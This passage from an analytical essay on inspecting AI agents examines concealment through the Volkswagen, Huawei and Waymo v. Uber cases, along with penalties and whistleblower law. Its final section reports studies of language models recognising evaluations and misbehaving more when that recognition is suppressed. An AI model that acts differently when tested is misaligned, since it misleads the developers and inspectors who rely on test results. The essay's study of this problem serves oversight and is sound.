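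The two routes can also be combined. OpenAI's 61-page monitoring report is private under the terms of an invitation, but a contract between two companies doesn't bind the Commission. If the Commission needed the report to check whether OpenAI was meeting its duties for a model on the EU market, it could request the report under Article 91, and OpenAI would risk a fine if it left pages out. Regulators would then have the results of a deep inspection that they couldn't easily have done themselves. But developers might respond by asking their next evaluators to write less down, so the Code should require a full written report whenever an outside evaluator tests a model.

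## Where inspection fails against deliberate concealment

Every inspection so far has depended on the inspected company handing over roughly what it was asked for. Determined concealment is a deliberate effort to make an inspection miss the truth while appearing to comply. A developer that wanted to hide why its agent paid the thief could do it in five ways:

- Never record the evidence. The scaffold leaves account numbers out of the log.
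- Destroy it. Someone deletes the log after the real supplier calls.
- Withhold it. The developer produces the log but not an engineer's email warning that the approval check ignores account numbers.
- Substitute a clean version. The expert tests an agent with a working check, while customers get the old one.
- Bury it. The engineer's email arrives among two million others, a week before trial.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

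In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides were about to tighten. Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and drove each car through a published schedule of speeds. According to facts Volkswagen later admitted to the US Department of Justice, supervisors realised they could not build an engine that would both meet the limits and sell, so they had engineers write software that recognised the schedule. The car ran its emission controls properly during a test and cut them back on the road.

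Some engineers objected. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor heard how the software worked, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They explained this in a document to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy it. The engineers then improved the software by making it also check whether the steering wheel had turned, since nobody steers a car during a test on rollers.

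People who had no access to Volkswagen's code exposed the concealment. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed laboratory tests on rollers. The third car met the limit except on hilly roads, so faulty equipment is an unlikely explanation for the other two cars' results.

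Regulators still needed more than 18 months to get an admission. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how regulators asked increasingly specific questions while Volkswagen staff supplied data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults. The company confessed in September 2015, but employees kept deleting files afterward, according to 6abc's *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal*. About 590,000 cars in the US had the software. The settlement required Volkswagen to start testing its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to catch it.

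Researchers later read the engine software, also without an invitation. Their copies came from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums, according to *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022). In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues searched 926 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device (the legal term for such a cheat) in 406 of them, spanning eight years. They also found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, had written the code and that Volkswagen had switched it on through the settings. A reviewer given only the code might therefore have seen a dormant function. The wholesaler's expert should ask for the scaffold's settings as well as its code, because a single setting could turn off the approval check.

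Testers can also catch this kind of cheat by changing the test slightly. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a car through a variation on the official European schedule, keeping its speed within 14 km/h of the original throughout. The car emitted 3.24 times as much nitrogen oxides as on the official schedule, an increase of 404 milligrams per kilometre. The wholesaler's expert could do the same with a doctored invoice by changing its layout and wording but keeping the fraud. If the agent refuses to pay the original but pays most of the variations, the developer may have trained it on the original.

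### Huawei's source code

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened a centre in Banbury, England, in 2010 so that British security specialists could examine its products and source code. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff held the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and from 2014 a board chaired by the head of Britain's cyber security agency oversaw their work. In 2018 the centre had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues.

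Staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre could not establish that the source code they read was the code running on Huawei's equipment. A build process turns source code into a binary, the program that the equipment runs. The staff tried to rebuild Huawei's products from source and compare the results with the binaries Huawei shipped. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* concluded that nobody could yet be confident that they matched.

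In Huawei's build process, some tools gave different results from the same code, the build machines contained leftovers from earlier products, and components with the same version number had different contents. The centre could repeat the build for only one of four pilot products, and no British operator could install that version. The centre had reported many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings.

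Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* inferred that Huawei could show inspectors a clean version and install another with a back door. The HCSEC Oversight Board did not allege this, and Britain's cyber security agency did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state. But the inspectors could not rule out a substitution, because they could not have distinguished an honest company with poor engineering from a dishonest one using poor engineering as an excuse. In its 2021 report, the board saw progress in matching code to binaries but no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality.

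An agent developer should have to show that its build is repeatable before an expert spends months reading the code. If the build is repeatable, attestation can tie the code the expert read to the program that serves customers.

### Waymo v. Uber

Waymo, the self-driving car company that began as a Google project, sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had taken its trade secrets to a start-up that Uber then bought. The court gave Waymo fast discovery and eleven inspections of Uber's facilities and designs. In April it appointed a special master, John Cooper. The Recorder profiled him that June in *Meet the Lawyer Playing Traffic Cop* (2017).

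On 22 November, twelve days before the trial was due to start, the judge, William Alsup, received a letter from federal prosecutors, who had interviewed a former Uber security analyst, Richard Jacobs, in a separate criminal investigation. Months of discovery had turned up no mention of Jacobs. That May, his lawyer had sent one of Uber's in-house lawyers a 37-page letter alleging that Uber had a unit for acquiring competitors' trade secrets. According to 9to5Google, Jacobs also alleged that staff used Wickr, an app whose messages disappear, to avoid leaving a paper trail.

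Reuters' *A New Letter in Uber's Courtroom Fight Against Alphabet's Waymo Raises Questions* (2017) reports that Uber settled the complaint by paying Jacobs $4.5 million, including a consulting contract, and his lawyer $3 million. Uber's in-house lawyer, Angela Padilla, testified that she had not shown the letter to the lawyers defending Uber against Waymo. She denied a cover-up and said Uber had seen the letter as an attempt to get money. Outside lawyers can search only the files they know about, so even honest ones could have missed the letter.

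Two accounts of how prosecutors learned of the allegations differ, though both may be true. Reuters reports that Jacobs's lawyer sent the Justice Department a similar letter, while Courthouse News reports that Uber sent the department the letter in June. Axios' *Here's the ex-Uber employee's letter that delayed the Waymo trial* (2017) reports that Cooper found Uber should have given Waymo the letter but not Jacobs's resignation email or the settlement. "This needle was in Uber's hands the whole time," he wrote, as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Uber should have given court an ex-employee's letter about 'fraud and theft'*.

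The letter did not prove Waymo's case. In court, Jacobs retreated from the letter's claim that he knew Uber had used covert methods to steal from Waymo. Alsup ruled in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018) that Waymo could use the letter only to contradict Jacobs if he testified. Waymo could also tell the jury about the disappearing messages as a possible reason it had not found more evidence, and Uber could reply that Waymo used such messages too.

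Ordinary discovery did uncover the destruction of evidence. Levandowski, Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick and two others had exchanged hundreds of text messages that no longer existed, and Levandowski had supposedly destroyed five discs. Uber did not dispute that this material was permanently lost.

Waymo also received too much material too late. In September an appeals court rejected Levandowski's attempt to keep documents about the start-up's purchase secret, and what Alsup called an "avalanche" followed. Uber then disclosed that it had just found about 15,000 of Levandowski's emails and 85 gigabytes of other files. Alsup postponed the trial, but he would not let Waymo argue that producing documents near the end of discovery was misconduct. The case shows how burying evidence in a mass of late documents would hurt an opponent, but it does not show that Uber did this on purpose.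 The publishers suing OpenAI make a similar allegation about 78 million chat logs.

### How the hiding came to light

| Form | Case | How it came to light | What might have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recording | Disappearing messages at Uber | A former employee's letter | A duty to keep work messages; for an agent, required log fields and a second log that the scaffold can't write to |
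| Destroying | Uber's deleted texts and the five discs | Discovery | Copies, or at least hashes, held by an outsider |
| Withholding | The Jacobs letter | Prosecutors | Sworn questions to in-house lawyers about staff complaints |
| Substituting | Volkswagen's test mode | Measurements on the road | Unannounced variations on the test, and checks on cars in ordinary use |
| Burying | Levandowski's late emails (not shown to be deliberate) | Uber's own disclosure | A list, at the start, of everywhere the company stores data |

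Outsiders exposed the two most serious deceptions. Regulators had tested Volkswagen's cars for years, but the breakthrough came from a university's road tests. In Waymo's lawsuit, it came from a criminal investigation, even though Waymo had a special master and a very forceful legal team.

The pattern has exceptions. The missing texts surfaced in discovery, probably because a message has a sender and at least one recipient, and deletion tends to leave traces. In Banbury, the inspectors themselves discovered that they could not match the code to the product. Contag and colleagues found another defeat device, in the Fiat 500X, by reading its software. The device used a timer, which is enough to beat a test of known length. But outside measurement in road tests had already raised suspicions about Fiat Chrysler, so people at least knew where to look.

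Inspectors seem to do reasonably well when they know something should exist and can notice that it is missing. They do badly when the company knows the test in advance, or when nobody outside suspects that a document exists. These are only a few cases, though, and all of them became public, so the table leaves out any concealment that was never discovered.

For an agent, the nearest equivalent of a road test is a record of how it handles real invoices. Suppose the wholesaler's expert finds that the agent pays 1 percent of doctored invoices, and an insurer has records of 400 doctored invoices that reached customers' agents. If the expert's result holds in real use, the agents should have paid about four. If they paid 40, either the real invoices are harder to spot or the expert tested a different agent from the one customers use. The insurer would have to count refused invoices too, since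 customers mostly report the ones that cost them money.

### Penalties for lost evidence

Under Rule 37(e), a judge may draw an adverse inference from lost electronic evidence, or decide the whole case, only if the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of it. Before this requirement was introduced in 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed an adverse inference for mere negligence, according to *Rule 37(e)*. The rule's drafters wanted a uniform standard and thought such severe measures should require intent. They also removed the need for the opponent to show harm once intent is established. Most judges decide intent themselves, but some leave it to the jury (Allman, 2024).

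A company rarely writes down that it is deleting files to win a lawsuit, so judges have to infer intent from the circumstances. In *Alabama Aircraft Industries v. Boeing* (2017), a court inferred intent partly because nobody could credibly explain the deletion. In the Waymo case, Judge Alsup saw "considerable ground" for arguing that Uber had the necessary intent, but he postponed the decision until he could hear Waymo's evidence at trial. The parties settled before he decided, for about $245 million according to Zapproved.

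Alsup ruled that Uber's duty to preserve evidence began in January 2016, more than a year before Waymo sued. Uber had earlier argued that it foresaw the lawsuit when it began buying the start-up, which would have kept its discussions privileged. When later accused of destroying evidence, it argued that it had not foreseen the lawsuit. Alsup called this reversal "a performance deserving of an Academy Award". By the same reasoning, if the agent developer's own alarm had gone off when the thief was paid, the wholesaler could argue that the duty began that day, three weeks before anyone complained.

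The rule has large gaps for agents. A developer that never logged account numbers has lost no evidence, so the rule doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover evidence that the developer still has but withholds. A judge can order the developer to produce that evidence and pay the other side's legal fees for the dispute, but those fees may be small compared with what the developer gains by hiding it.

### When hiding pays

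If a company cares only about money, hiding pays when

G > p × L

where G is what it gains by hiding, p is the chance that someone finds out, and L is everything it loses if they do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer would lose $30 million in refunds and sales by admitting that its approval check is broken. If it hides the fault, it estimates a 10 percent chance of being exposed, in which case it would lose the same $30 million plus $70 million in penalties. Its expected loss from hiding is 10 percent of $100 million, or $10 million, so hiding saves it $20 million on average. Admitting the fault would become the less expensive choice only if the total loss from exposure exceeded $300 million or the chance of exposure exceeded 30 percent, so better inspection can deter concealment as much as tripling the loss.

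An adverse inference alone does little to change this calculation. If the missing log would have lost the developer the $48,200 case, presuming the worst about the log costs it about the same amount, so deleting the log pays off unless discovery is certain. If the chance of discovery is 25 percent, the total loss would have to exceed $192,800, four times the sum in dispute, to deter deletion. The AI Act's fines are a much stronger deterrent. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine of €600 million would outweigh any gain below €60 million even at a 10 percent chance of discovery.

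Contag and colleagues observe that regulators have to rely on heavy fines because testing alone is so unlikely to reveal software that cheats. Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows the limits of that approach. 6abc put its total cost at about $21 billion, or roughly $35,600 for each of the 590,000 cars in the United States, which is more than any plausible profit on a car. But a manager in 2006 who thought the chance of discovery was 1 percent would have expected a cost of only $356 per car. The supervisors who approved the software were also not the shareholders who paid for it a decade later. Personal liability would help by making managers bear some of the cost themselves.

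Reducing penalties for companies that confess encourages them to do so once investigators are close, but a company that expects the discount has less to fear when it first decides whether to conceal something. Volkswagen reduced its penalty by confessing, when the law allowed a fine of $17 billion to $34 billion, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges, Will Pay $4.3 Billion Fine* (2017). It would be better to reserve the largest discounts for companies that confess before anyone asks.

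### Protecting insiders

Volkswagen's engineers raised objections for years, but only with their own managers. An engineer who had gone to a regulator in 2006 could have ended the scheme before the first car was sold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the largest models, but only those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act counts an event as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

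Deleting the wholesaler's log would fall far below that. An engineer who reported it would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected breach of any law to a government agency or a manager. The new Act doesn't list private evaluators as protected recipients, so the Act would not clearly help an engineer who told METR. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers involved this kind of contact.

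The EU's protection is broader. Its Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it extends to contractors, job applicants and former staff. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They can go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since late 2025. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower after a report has to prove that the report was not the reason.

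The directive also protects some people who go public, including those who reasonably believe that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach because someone may conceal or destroy the evidence. That would fit a case like Volkswagen's, but the directive covers only breaches of the EU laws it lists, so a simple contract dispute over $48,200 would probably not qualify.

### When the model recognises the test

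An agent can also behave differently under inspection without any dishonesty by its developer. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise a test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests from its training data, which contains many examples of them. The results may then mislead the developer as much as the inspector.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both were better at spotting tests of agents than tests in ordinary chat. Models have improved much since then, so current ones would probably score higher than 0.83.

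Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change what a model does, though it doesn't necessarily do so. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

Legal deterrents don't work well when a model behaves differently in tests without the developer's knowledge. A developer that didn't know had no intent to deceive, and although a fine gives it a reason to look harder, the fine has no direct effect on the model's behaviour. An inspector also can't infer fraud just because test results differ from real use, since the difference may have arisen without the developer's involvement. Training records would help to show whether the developer was responsible. If they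 include thousands of examples that closely resemble the expert's secret invoices, the developer would need to explain why.
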